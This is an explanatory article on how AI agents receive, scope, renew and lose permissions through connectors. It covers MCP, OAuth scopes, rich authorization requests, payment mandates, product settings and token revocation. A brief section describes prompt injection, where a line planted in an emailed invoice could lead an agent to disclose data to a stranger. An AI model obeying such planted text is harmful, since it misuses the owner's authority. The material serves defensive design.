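# Standing permissions for AI agents that act through connectors: scope, expiry, withdrawal and security

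## How an AI agent gets permission to use another service

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and acting on the results. The tools are functions in other software, such as searching a mailbox or creating a file. When that software belongs to another company, the agent uses a connector to read or change data in that company's service. Some products call connectors apps or plugins. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok all have connectors for email.

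A standing permission is a decision made in advance that lets an agent carry out a class of actions through a connector without asking again. The alternative is per-action confirmation, a request for a person's approval immediately before a particular action. The large assistants offer both, and a user can combine them.

A small business owner might have an AI agent with connectors to mail, cloud files and a calendar. Every Friday, the agent should collect the week's invoices from the mailbox, save them in one folder and send a summary to the owner's accountant. A week with four invoices might take ten actions: one search, four attachments to open, four files to save and one message to send. At that rate, an owner who confirmed every action would answer 520 requests a year, and one who confirmed only the saving and sending would answer 260. A standing permission would spare the owner these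 repeated requests. The agent can also reach the calendar, although the task doesn't require it.

### From a sentence to a change in the service

A language model only produces output. It "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It emits a tool call, which is a structured request to run one function with given inputs. Other software runs the function and returns the result. The model then uses the result to produce its next request, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or something else stops it. Permission checks take place after the model emits a request and before the function runs.

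Connectors commonly offer their tools to AI agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose use has grown quickly. In July 2026 the project behind it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions.

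Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the assistant's own application. Clients inside it carry the messages, and a server at the other end stands in front of the mailbox or the file store. On a Friday the invoice request takes this route:

1. The host obtains each server's list of tools. Every entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. The host passes these to the model along with the owner's sentence.
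2. The model selects a tool and emits a call, in this case a search of the mailbox for the past week's invoices.
3. The host looks up its own rule for that tool, which may let the call run, hold it for approval or block it.
4. If the call may run, the client sends it to the mail server with a credential that represents the access the owner has given.
5. The mail service checks the credential and, if it covers the search, carries the search out.
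6. The result travels back to the host, which adds it to the material in front of the model, and the model emits the next call.

The tenth call sends the summary. Shortened, and with an invented tool name, it might look like this:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_message",
            "arguments": {"to": "accountant@example.com",
                          "subject": "Invoices, week 49",
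                          "body": "Four invoices this week ..."}}}
```

Sending the message uses the same format as the search, although the search doesn't change the mailbox and nobody can unsend the message once the accountant has it. Surapani and colleagues count both as tool invocations, which they define as any request through a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute or transmit. They include reading because it also needs authorisation, even where the consequences are smaller.

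The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is stateless, meaning each request is self-contained, so every request must include the credential. The credential can also affect which tools the model sees. MCP's *Tools* specification (2026) lets a server list only the tools that the caller's access permits, so a mail server could leave the send function off the list for an agent that may only read.

### The provider grant and the assistant setting

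Two separate decisions stand in the path of each call, and different companies enforce them.

The provider grant is the access that the outside service gives the assistant. The user approves it once, on the service's own consent screen, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act in another without sharing a password. When an outside app asks for access to a Google account, for example, Google shows the user which of its services the app wants to access and what the app could do with the data there. If the user agrees, the assistant receives a token, a string of characters that it uses as its credential from then on, so the user does not have to go through the consent screen each time the assistant runs.

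The assistant setting is the rule inside the AI product that the host checks at each tool call. Anthropic lets administrators of company accounts set a single tool or a whole category to Always allow, Needs approval or Blocked. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: Always ask, Allow read actions, Allow low-risk actions and Allow all actions. The standard account-wide menu leaves out Allow all actions, though it may be available for an individual app. Changing the level affects when ChatGPT asks for approval, but it does not disconnect the app or withdraw the provider grant, such as the access Google gave.

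An agent can do only what both decisions allow, and normally only what the user could do by hand. Write *R* for the actions open to the user's own account in the service, *G* for those the provider grant covers, and *S* for those the assistant setting lets through, with or without a request for approval. The effective permission is then the overlap of all three:

*E* = *R* ∩ *G* ∩ *S*

If the owner cannot open a colleague's folder, neither can the agent, whatever the setting. The main combinations have the following results for the summary to the accountant, assuming the owner's account can send mail.

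| Provider grant for mail | Assistant setting for the send tool | The Friday summary |
|---|---|---|
| Read and send | Always allow | Goes out |
| Read and send | Needs approval | Waits for the owner |
| Read and send | Blocked | The host stops the call |
| Read only | Always allow | The mail service refuses the call |

A blocked tool and a read-only grant both keep the agent from sending the message, but the host enforces the block and the mail service enforces the grant. If the host has a fault, or someone loosens the setting by mistake, the block no longer works, but the mail service still rejects the message.

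Products differ in how far they rely on the service's permissions or the assistant's own settings to limit an agent. xAI's Gmail connector starts with read-only access and asks Google for permission to send only when an organisation's administrators have switched on the send tools. Claude's connector asks for broader access from the start. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Google's consent screen already mentions sending, but Claude's default setting makes it ask before it sends, replies to or forwards each message. In Auto mode, Claude asks only if an automated check flags the action or the organisation requires approval, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. For somebody who only wants to search old mail, xAI's arrangement looks safer, because a mistake in the assistant's software cannot cause an email to be sent. Anyone who later wants to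 send mail would presumably have to go through the consent screen again.

Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* calls the same two steps connecting and permitting, and compares connectors to a mixture of a phone's app permissions and a third-party mail program. The group also claims that connectors require full access to the service behind them, which is too strong as a general claim because xAI's connectors start with read-only access. Its concern about the permitting step is more convincing. It warns that people who are tired of consent screens will be tempted to tick the box that always allows access and never think about it again.

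In company accounts, some custom connectors use one shared credential. Anthropic notes that the agent can then reach whatever that credential can reach, even if the individual user's own rights are narrower. OpenAI cautions that controls on an app's direct actions do not necessarily restrict information from data already synced into ChatGPT. Administrators can also add limits that members cannot lift. If a member's role and the connector's setting conflict, Claude applies the stricter one.

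The general principles of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) require hosts to obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this. Its rules on tools add that a human should always be able to deny a call, but leave the interface design to whoever builds the product. In practice, it is up to the host whether clicking "Always allow" once counts as consent for a message sent months later.

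### Authority, permission, grant and approval

The word permission has covered several different things so far. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research in that area, separate four:

- **Authority** is the whole range of resources that a user, agent or service may access and the effects it may produce. The business owner's authority takes in the entire mailbox, all the files and the calendar.
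- A **permission** is one specific allowed operation, such as saving a file in the invoice folder.
- A **grant** hands part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. Here it would be the Friday task, with its one folder and its one accountant.
- An **approval** is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant.

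Zhou and Zhang also distinguish all of this from the availability of a tool. The calendar functions are available to the invoice agent, but the Friday task does not authorise it to use them.

A grant in this sense is much narrower than the provider grant. Google's token may cover reading and sending mail, but it contains nothing about invoices or an accountant. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar case in which a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records the content and recipient correctly, but the credential it issues gives a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential and would also deliver to Bob. The restriction is lost even though no component has malfunctioned. Zhou and Zhang propose adding the missing limits to the service's own checks or enforcing them before the request reaches the service.

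The assistant setting does not close this gap by itself. If the send tool is set to "Always allow", the agent can message the accountant or anyone else, unless another rule restricts recipients. A draft (2026) at the IETF, the body that develops many internet standards, proposes that the user delegate authority to the agent and that services consider the user's context when deciding whether to admit a request. This would help the mail service establish whom the agent is acting for, but not necessarily what the user had asked for.

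### Why an agent differs from an ordinary connected app

Outside programs had access to people's mailboxes well before language models did. A travel app that copies flight bookings into a calendar makes the calls its programmers wrote, under the conditions they set. The user has to trust the company, but a reviewer could in principle read the code and list what the app will do with its access. According to Zhou and Zhang, conventional systems differ from agents in that they fix the possible calls in code and keep the control logic separate from untrusted data, while an agent decides what to do at run time, based on text that mixes instructions with whatever it has found.

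The owner has to grant access before anyone knows what steps the agent will take. Suppose an agent handles invoices that arrive as email attachments, and one Friday a supplier sends a link to a shared file instead, which nobody planned for. Permission limited to email attachments would make the agent miss the invoice, but permission broad enough to cover the shared file would also cover many other documents. On responsibility, Surapani and colleagues note that the person who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. A valid credential therefore does little to show that the right person has authorised this action, for this task, in the present context, which is what matters on their account.

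Some of the text that shapes the agent's plan also comes from strangers, because anyone who knows the owner's address can send mail to it. Surapani and colleagues observe that this makes an inbox both something to protect and a source of untrusted content. The agent cannot simply ignore that content, because it includes the amounts and due dates. Zhou and Zhang address this by distinguishing between informing a decision and authorising one. The agent may use a trusted directory to find the accountant's address. But a line in an invoice requesting that a copy go to somebody else is a proposal for a new disclosure, and its arrival in the mailbox does not authorise that disclosure.

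A human bookkeeper would usually notice the difference, but a language model can't be relied on to do so. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program led to use its own authority for someone not entitled to it. The term goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler that held authority from both its user and its own installation, and overwrote a billing file because it could not keep the two apart. In the invoice case, the agent has the owner's authority but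 reads some text written by a stranger. If that text prompted a call, the call would reach the mail service with the same valid token as any other.

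## What a standing permission can limit: services, actions, resources and amounts

The small business owner can limit the Friday task to this week's invoices, one folder, one accountant and one message. A standing permission rarely preserves all of those limits. The provider grant usually reduces them to a few broad labels, and the assistant setting reduces them to a choice for each tool or app. Two newer formats can record more of the owner's intended limits, including amounts of money, but the core standard for connectors includes neither format.

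### How an OAuth authorization runs

OAuth expresses access in scopes, which are short labels such as `files:read`. Each service defines its own. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which belongs to the version released on 28 July 2026, describes how a connector obtains them over the web. Three programs take part: the client inside the assistant, the MCP server in front of the data, and an authorization server that deals with the user and issues tokens. One company may run both servers. When the invoice agent first tries to reach the owner's file store, the process runs as follows:

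1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with status code 401, which means that the request needs authorization. The refusal can name the scope required, for example `files:read`, and it points to a document about the server.
2. The client reads the document to find the right authorization server, and identifies itself there with a client ID.
3. The client opens the owner's browser at the authorization server. Its request lists the scopes it wants and, in a field called `resource`, the one MCP server where it intends to use the token.
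4. The owner signs in, sees what the assistant is asking for, and agrees or declines.
5. If the owner agrees, the authorization server sends a code back through the browser. The client trades the code for an access token. To do so it must also produce a secret that it created before opening the browser, so a thief who has only the code can't use it.
6. The client repeats its original request with the token attached. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this particular MCP server, and that its scopes cover the operation.

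While the token is valid, later requests repeat only step 6, which the owner does not see.

OAuth works best for limiting a token to one service. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to fill in the `resource` field and servers to reject any token meant for another server. Servers also may not pass the tokens they receive on to other services. Without such rules, a label like `read` could be ambiguous, since a mail service and a cloud store might both accept it.

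Authorization is optional in MCP, though. A connector that runs on the user's own computer should skip the authorization steps and take its credentials from its environment, which might be a key that somebody stored there. The key then sets the limits on access, and no consent screen appears.

It is also hard for a general-purpose client, such as an assistant, to know which scopes to request. Claude's directory alone listed more than 950 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The client should request the scopes listed in the server's refusal or, if none are listed there, every scope on the server's published list. The previous version of the MCP specification gave this reason for requesting them all: general-purpose clients typically know too little about a service to choose among its scopes, and requesting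 every scope leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user.

This is compatible with least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the access its task needs, as long as the published list is short. The list is supposed to contain only the scopes that basic use requires. But if a developer publishes every scope the service has, every client that falls back on the list will ask for all of them, and the owner will see them all on one long consent screen.

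### Asking for more access later

A client can start with little access and request more when an operation requires it. Suppose the invoice agent has `files:read` and tries to save its first invoice. The server returns status code 403 with the error `insufficient_scope` and the required scope, `files:write`. The client adds that scope to those it requested earlier, sends the owner back to the consent screen and, if the owner agrees, tries again. The specification's term for this is step-up authorization. Servers should list every scope an operation requires in one refusal, so that users don't have to go through several consent screens to save one file.

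This timing helps the owner, because a request for write access makes more sense when an invoice is waiting to be saved than on the day the owner installs the connector. But the access only grows, because the client adds new scopes to the old ones to keep the access it had, and no step in the process removes a scope once the job is done. An agent that needed write access on one Friday in March will normally still have it when it answers a question about an old contract in June.

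Product support for step-up consent has been patchy. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reported in February that the program offered no way to grant an extra scope during a session, so the user had to log out completely and start again. A month later, in *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a developer on OpenAI's forum described a discrepancy between the MCP specification and OpenAI's guidance for developers of servers for its apps. These are two individual reports, and both products may have changed since. They show why a developer might prefer to request broad access at the start. If step-up fails in some assistants, a connector that relies on it will look broken there.

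### What an ordinary scope leaves out

The labels are coarse even when the process works perfectly. The table compares what the owner intends with what a token carrying `files:read` would typically permit, assuming the service defines the label in the usual broad way.

| | What the owner has in mind | What `files:read` permits |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | This week's invoices | Every file the owner's account can open |
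| Purpose | A summary of amounts and due dates | Any use |
| Recipient | The accountant | No restriction on where the contents go next |
| Frequency | Once each Friday | Any number of reads while the token is valid |

A service can improve on this by defining narrower labels. Model Context Protocol also lets a server work out the required scope from the details of a request, so a file store could require a separate scope before it shares a document outside the company. But the service has to define each label in advance, and the label has to mean the same thing for all customers. A service could define a label for invoices in general, but a label for one owner's folder and that owner's accountant is not practical.

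The file store can control who opens a file, but it cannot detect what the agent does with the text afterwards. A limit on recipients therefore has to apply to the tool that sends the message, which may belong to another company. Purpose is harder still to limit, because the file store receives the same request to read an invoice whether the agent is preparing a summary or copying the data for a stranger.

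### Grants that include the details

Banks had to deal with overly broad permissions before AI agents did. An app that starts a single payment needs permission only for a certain amount to a certain payee, and a general scope for payments grants far more than that. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), a proposed internet standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell from May 2023, gives two examples of requests that ordinary scopes can't express: a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant, and permission to read one directory and write to one file.

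Their solution is a field named `authorization_details`. It holds a list of structured objects, each of which describes one kind of access. Suppose a single company runs the owner's mail and files. A grant for the Friday task might then look like this:

```json
[
  {"type": "https://office.example.com/mail-read",
   "actions": ["search", "read"],
   "datatypes": ["messages", "attachments"],
   "received_within_days": 7},

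  {"type": "https://office.example.com/files",
   "actions": ["create"],
   "identifier": "folder-invoices"},

  {"type": "https://office.example.com/mail-send",
   "actions": ["send"],
   "recipients": ["accountant@example.com"],
   "max_per_week": 1}
]
```

Every object must have a `type`, which determines the other fields it may contain. The standard defines some common fields, including `actions`, `datatypes`, `identifier` for a specific resource and `locations` for the service where the access applies. A service can add its own, such as `received_within_days`, `recipients` and `max_per_week`, which are invented for this example. The authorization server must reject any type or field it does not recognise. Otherwise, it could ignore an unfamiliar `recipients` field and issue permission to write to anybody.

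The grant uses separate objects because a single object permits every combination of the values it lists. If one object listed the actions "read" and "write" and the locations "mailbox" and "invoice folder", it would permit four combinations. The owner wants the agent only to read the mailbox and write to the folder, but this object would also let it alter the mailbox. Two objects, each with one action and one location, permit only the combinations the owner wants.

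The user can also fill in part of the grant. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an app that asks for access to bank accounts without naming any. The user picks the accounts on the consent screen, and the authorization server adds them to the grant before it issues the token. An invoice agent could ask for access to a folder in the same way, without knowing its name, and let the owner choose it.

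The authorization server has to make the details of the grant available to the service, either in the token or through a lookup when the token arrives. The service then compares them with each request. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a message approved for Alice could equally go to Bob. With this check, the mail service could refuse to send it to Bob because the grant would contain Alice's address.

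This only works if the service defines the types, designs a consent screen that people can follow, and writes the code that enforces every field. For a limit such as one message a week, the mail service must also count the messages. No field can establish what the agent uses its access for. A service could record "for the weekly summary" in the grant, but the file store would have no way to check whether the agent had kept to that purpose.

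Clients face obstacles too. An assistant needs to know which types a service accepts and what they should contain, and RFC 9396 leaves most of this to documentation and private agreement. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft standard from June, proposes a way for clients to discover the types automatically and a standard error for requests with insufficient details. Something like this looks necessary for a general assistant that connects to hundreds of services. Rich Authorization Requests is not among the ten standards and drafts that the current MCP specification builds on, so a connector that follows only the core specification uses ordinary scopes.

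### Spending limits that the user signs

Limits on amounts are most developed in payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, whose working groups are continuing to standardise it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The buyer may be asleep when that happens, so the permission has to be complete in advance.

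AP2 records such permissions in mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. An open mandate contains limits, and the user approves it before anyone knows the final purchase. A closed mandate covers one specific purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how they work together when the user is away:

1. The shopping agent drafts the limits from the user's request.
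2. A trusted screen shows the limits to the user and obtains a signed open mandate. This screen must run on ordinary code without a language model. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so another program that copied it could not use it.
3. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate with its own key and presents both mandates.
4. The company that holds the user's payment credentials compares the closed mandate with every payment limit in the open one. It releases a credential for the payment only if all of them hold. The merchant makes a similar check on the goods, using a separate pair of mandates.

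The checks in step 4 must also run in ordinary code. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, which is sensible because the agent reads web pages written by strangers.

A payment mandate can limit the size of a payment, the total budget, the payees and payment cards, the dates, and how often the agent may use the mandate. In a sample from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the open mandate allows up to $200 at one named merchant and expires after an hour. The agent signs a closed mandate for $199 thirteen seconds after the open mandate is created.

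For repeated payments the main conditions are easy to write down. Let *aₙ* be the amount of the *n*-th payment, *m* and *M* the smallest and largest amounts allowed, *B* the budget and *N* the maximum number of payments. The payment may go ahead only if

*m* ≤ *aₙ* ≤ *M*,  *a₁* + *a₂* + … + *aₙ* ≤ *B*,  and *n* ≤ *N*.

The documentation gives separate examples of these limits, including a maximum of $100.50 per payment, 12 monthly payments and a budget of $1,000. A mandate that combined the first two would allow 12 × $100.50 = $1,206 over a year, and adding the budget would reduce this to $1,000. An owner who gave an agent this mandate to pay a supplier would know that it could spend at most $1,000, even if somebody took control of it. A list of permitted payees would also restrict payments to businesses the owner had named.

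The published format is not yet clear about units of money. It defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, and the signed sample follows this rule, using 20000 for $200. The short example of the same limit uses 100.50, which is not a whole number and is presumably not meant as cents. The format states no unit for the budget. A developer who compared amounts in cents with a budget in dollars would get a limit a hundred times too small. The opposite mistake would be worse, because it would make the limit a hundred times too large.

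The verifier can check the size of one payment by looking at that payment alone, but to enforce a budget it must add up everything the agent has already spent under the mandate. Most permission systems for agents have no comparable check on totals. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization, name limits on accumulated actions as one of the two principal gaps that remain, along with enforcement while the agent is running. Mail needs a limit on totals too. The Friday task is meant to send one message to the accountant, and five hundred would be an incident, yet each message could pass a check that considers it alone.

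For a one-off purchase, AP2 also forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection of its previous attempt. This rule relies on the agent being honest, which the protocol doesn't assume, so a count kept by the verifier is better protection.

### What users and administrators can set in Claude

The assistant's permission setting applies to each tool separately, so it can have one rule for searching a mailbox and another for sending a message, but usually not different rules for different recipients.

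In Claude, the owners of a Team or Enterprise account can set tools to Always allow, Needs approval or Blocked for everyone in the account. They can set whole categories of tools at once, including read-only tools and tools that write or delete. Anthropic suggests letting Claude search and summarise email but not send any. Members cannot loosen these settings, but they can make Claude ask before each use of a particular tool, and can switch a whole connector on or off for one conversation.

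If the business in the example had a Team account, the owner could allow searching, opening and saving, require approval for sending, the most consequential step, and leave the calendar switched off. The owner would then get one approval request a week from the Friday task, or 52 a year, compared with 520 if every action needed confirmation. However, the save tool could write to any folder that the account and the provider grant allow, because "Always allow" applies to the whole tool.

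Organisations that manage authorization centrally can also narrow the provider grant. Their administrators can choose which scopes Claude may request when members connect a service. This is a stronger control than a setting in Claude for anything the organisation never wants to happen, because the outside service enforces it. A connector's use can also depend on who is asking. When someone uses Claude in a shared Slack channel, Anthropic restricts that person's own connectors to that person's requests, and Claude asks before it starts using them.

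Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's platform have different options. In Anthropic's *Permission policies*, `always_allow` runs a tool without confirmation and `always_ask` pauses the session until an answer arrives. A third policy, `auto`, leaves each call to an automatic check. No policy blocks a tool, so developers disable any tool they want to rule out.

The defaults differ according to where the tools come from. Anthropic's built-in tools start at `always_allow`, and tools from an MCP server start at `always_ask`, so that a tool added to the server later does not run without approval. A developer can change the default for a whole set of tools and then make exceptions. For a mail connector in the invoice agent, with invented tool names, the configuration might be:

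```yaml
- type: mcp_toolset
  mcp_server_name: mail
  default_config:
    permission_policy:
      type: always_ask
  configs:
    - name: search_messages
      permission_policy:
        type: always_allow
    - name: open_attachment
      permission_policy:
        type: always_allow
```

Any mail tool that the developer has not listed, including the one for sending, will wait for approval. The configuration has no field for the accountant's address. It also does not guarantee that a person reads the approval request, because the platform sends the request to the developer's application and waits for the application to answer. A careless developer could write a line of code that approves every request without showing it to the user, and the platform would receive the same reply as if the user had approved it. These policies do not cover tools that run inside the developer's application,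 so the developer has to supply the checks for those tools.

### What users and administrators can set in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has four permission levels, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". They group actions by how much harm they might do, and the chosen level covers every tool in the app. With "Allow read actions", the owner of the Friday task would still get the 260 requests a year for saving and sending.

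A user can choose a default level for all apps and a different level for one connected account, which helps someone who has linked both a private and a business mailbox. Users can also create a standing permission from an approval request, which may offer "Always allow" in addition to allowing or declining the action. "Always allow" covers the app's supported future actions. OpenAI offers this option only for eligible personal accounts that the user has deliberately connected. Members of a managed workspace do not get it for these approvals, and it is unavailable for actions that require an additional safety review.

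OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes three separate controls for workspace administrators. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, roles determine who may use an app. For apps that support it, action control determines whether the app can take all actions, only read, or take a custom selection of actions. App permissions determine when ChatGPT has to ask for permission, with options that may include Always ask, Any changes, Important actions and Never ask. Apps are off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces and on by default in Business workspaces.

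| Product | Who chooses | Options for approval | Narrowest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Team and Enterprise | Account owners | Always allow, Needs approval, Blocked | One tool |
| Anthropic's developer platform | The developer | `always_allow`, `always_ask`, `auto` | One tool |
| ChatGPT, personal | The user | Always ask, Allow read, Allow low-risk, Allow all | One connected account |
| ChatGPT, workspaces | Administrators | Always ask, Any changes, Important actions, Never ask | One app |

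OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes Parameter Constraints, which let Enterprise administrators restrict the inputs that ChatGPT may send to a tool. They can limit the recipient field of an email tool to approved domains, file sharing to people inside the company, or a code connector to the company's own repositories. They can also restrict an email search to messages from approved senders, which would keep much of the text strangers write away from the agent. ChatGPT can see the rules before it tries an action, so it can explain the restriction to the user and help rephrase the request.

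An Enterprise administrator could therefore come close to the owner's rule about the accountant by allowing only the accounting firm's domain. This constraint would restrict the address but not the message's content. OpenAI presents the constraint as a control for Enterprise administrators, so the small business in the example would not have it.

According to the June 2026 whitepaper, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it changes anything in an outside service. The more recent administrators' guide lists "Never ask" as an option, so an administrator should not rely on the whitepaper's statement.

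### Which rule applies when settings disagree

When different parties have set rules for the same tool call, the products generally apply the stricter one. In Claude, for example, if a member's role and the organisation's setting differ, the stricter of the two applies.

Claude's Enterprise plan offers role limits, which apply only to members whose role type is Custom. Anthropic warns that owners who test a connector with their own account may not see what their members will see. An owner might see a message go out without a request for approval and wrongly conclude that the limit had failed.

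In ChatGPT, a user's saved approval does not override the workspace's restrictions, the outside service's permissions or OpenAI's safety checks. ChatGPT denies some sensitive actions outright, without asking the user.

Within one party's own settings, by contrast, the more specific rule replaces the general one and may well be looser. A developer on Anthropic's platform can set a whole connector to `always_ask` and exempt a single tool. A ChatGPT user's choice for one mailbox replaces the account-wide default. Workspace administrators can select Never ask for a particular app even where the workspace-wide menu doesn't include it. Anyone checking how much an organisation has approved in advance therefore has to look at each app, since a cautious default may have permissive exceptions.

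### A request for narrower approvals

In June 2026 a ChatGPT user asked OpenAI for a standing permission between confirming everything and allowing everything. The user's post, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, describes using ChatGPT to maintain a list of work items in Notion, a service for shared notes and databases. ChatGPT often updated fields such as an item's status or estimate. It asked for confirmation every time, and the user always agreed.

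In the post, the user proposes four alternatives: always allowing one specific action, always allowing updates to selected pages or databases, allowing bulk updates for the next 30 minutes, and requiring confirmation only for destructive actions. The user wanted any such permission to be optional, visible in the settings and easy to revoke. This is only one person's request, but it identifies the missing limits. The risk in this work depends mainly on which page the agent changes and for how long it may do so, and the user could not specify either in the approval request.

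ChatGPT's current options meet part of the request. "Always allow" would end the interruptions for an eligible personal account, but it covers the app's other supported actions as well as field updates. "Allow low-risk actions" sounds closer to what the user wanted, but OpenAI lists editing a record as an example of an action that may need additional review, so ChatGPT might keep asking for approval. OpenAI lists no option that applies only to selected pages or ends after 30 minutes. In Claude, account owners can allow one specific tool, which matches the first proposal, but the three settings have no field for a page or a time either.

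Parameter Constraints might restrict access to chosen pages in an Enterprise workspace if the Notion tool takes the page or database as an input. Rich Authorization Requests could express both the page limit, with the page as an `identifier`, and an expiry that the user sets on the consent screen. Notion would have to define and enforce such a grant, and the assistant would have to be able to request it.

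## How permissions expire and how they are withdrawn

A permission ends when it reaches a preset limit or when somebody withdraws it. Users can't choose an end date for "Always allow" in ChatGPT or Claude, so these permissions last until someone remembers to change them. Withdrawal involves more than one company, and an agent may keep acting for a while after the user withdraws permission.

### How long a permission can last

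| Duration | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| One action | "Allow once" in ChatGPT | The action runs |
| One session | The tool policies of a session on Anthropic's agent platform | The session ends |
| One task | Permission to process this Friday's invoices | Somebody decides that the task is finished |
| A fixed period | The sample payment mandate in AP2, valid for an hour | The time runs out |
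| Until withdrawn | "Always allow" in ChatGPT | The user changes the setting |

A permission that lasts for a single task is the hardest kind to enforce. The mail service cannot detect when the agent has dealt with all the invoices, and if a supplier is late, even the owner may not be sure. A fixed period is more practical. For example, the owner could let Friday's permission lapse at six in the evening, if the provider offered that choice.

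An end date also ends access that people forget to withdraw. If the invoice agent's access expired every 90 days, the owner would go through about four consent screens a year. If the owner stopped using the agent and forgot about it, its access would end within three months. Without an end date, the agent could still read the mailbox years later.

Even an approval for one action can become outdated. On Anthropic's agent platform, a session that needs approval normally waits indefinitely for an answer. If an owner approves Friday's message the following Wednesday, the summary in it may be wrong because an invoice has been corrected since then. Zhou and Zhang point out that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval can invalidate a message already in a queue. The software therefore has to check the permission when it prepares the message and again when it sends it.

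### Short-lived tokens and automatic renewal

OAuth can use two tokens for the provider grant. The access token accompanies each request to the service and often expires within hours. The assistant keeps the refresh token and sends it only to the authorization server to get a new access token.

Suppose an agent searches its owner's mailbox for invoices every Friday, using access tokens that last 60 minutes. Each week the previous token has expired, so the agent presents its refresh token and receives a new access token, without the owner seeing a consent screen. This can continue for as long as the authorization server accepts the refresh token. The owner has in effect given a standing permission, even though no access token lasts longer than an hour.

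The short lifetime of an access token still limits the damage if it is stolen. Access tokens are sent with every request, which gives a thief more chances to copy one, but a thief who has only the access token can use it for an hour at most. Someone who steals a refresh token, along with any credentials the authorization server requires for renewal, can keep getting new access tokens.

OpenAI encrypts the refresh tokens it stores for ChatGPT's apps. It creates access tokens only as needed, holds each one in memory during the call and discards it almost immediately afterwards. When a provider issues single-use refresh tokens, OpenAI stores the replacement after each renewal. The tokens never enter the model's input, which makes them much harder to extract through prompt injection. An attacker who controls the agent's behaviour can still misuse a token without seeing it.

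An assistant may need a scope named `offline_access` to receive a refresh token. Requesting this scope is the usual way to get one in OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, an app without the scope may lose access when the original authorization expires, and users may have to sign in again. OpenAI presents this as a connection problem for developers to fix. For the owner, a request for offline access on a consent screen is also a choice about how long the assistant may keep its access, whereas the other scopes cover what it may reach. An app that cannot renew its access will lose it without anyone having to act.

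### From the user's click to the service's refusal

A user can withdraw a provider grant from either end, by disconnecting the account in the assistant or by removing the assistant on the provider's own settings page. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, standardises the message that an assistant can send in the first case. If the assistant uses it, revocation runs as follows:

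1. The owner disconnects the mail account in the assistant.
2. The assistant sends the token to the provider's authorization server and identifies itself.
3. The server checks the assistant's identity and confirms that the token belongs to it.
4. The server invalidates the token. Depending on its policy, it may also invalidate other tokens from the same consent, and the consent itself.
5. The server replies with status code 200. If it replies with 503 instead, the assistant must assume that the token still exists, and may try again later.
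6. The mail service finds out about the change and refuses the agent's next call.

The message in step 2 is short. With invented values, it looks like this:

```http
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: login.mail.example.com
Authorization: Basic YXNzaXN0YW50OnNlY3JldA==
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

token=r7Kq2example&token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

The effect of a revocation request depends on which token the assistant sends. Every server that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends this for access tokens. On a server that cannot revoke access tokens, revoking the refresh token prevents renewal, but the current access token works until it expires. Revoking only the access token may achieve even less, because the server is allowed to leave the refresh token valid, and the assistant could then use it to get a new access token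 immediately.

Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the token revocation procedure to clean up tokens when a user logs out or uninstalls an app. They say it is generally not meant as a defence against token theft.

### The gap before a revoked token stops working

The standard calls for the authorization server to invalidate a token immediately, but notes that the change may reach some servers later than others. The longer delay usually occurs in step 6 and depends on how the mail service checks tokens.

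Self-contained access tokens carry their scopes, expiry time and a digital signature, so the mail service can check them without contacting the authorization server. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about the interfaces between programs, explains that the signature proves a trusted issuer created the token, but can't prove that the issuer hasn't since withdrawn it. If the service checks nothing else, the token works until it expires, even after an administrator has disabled the account.

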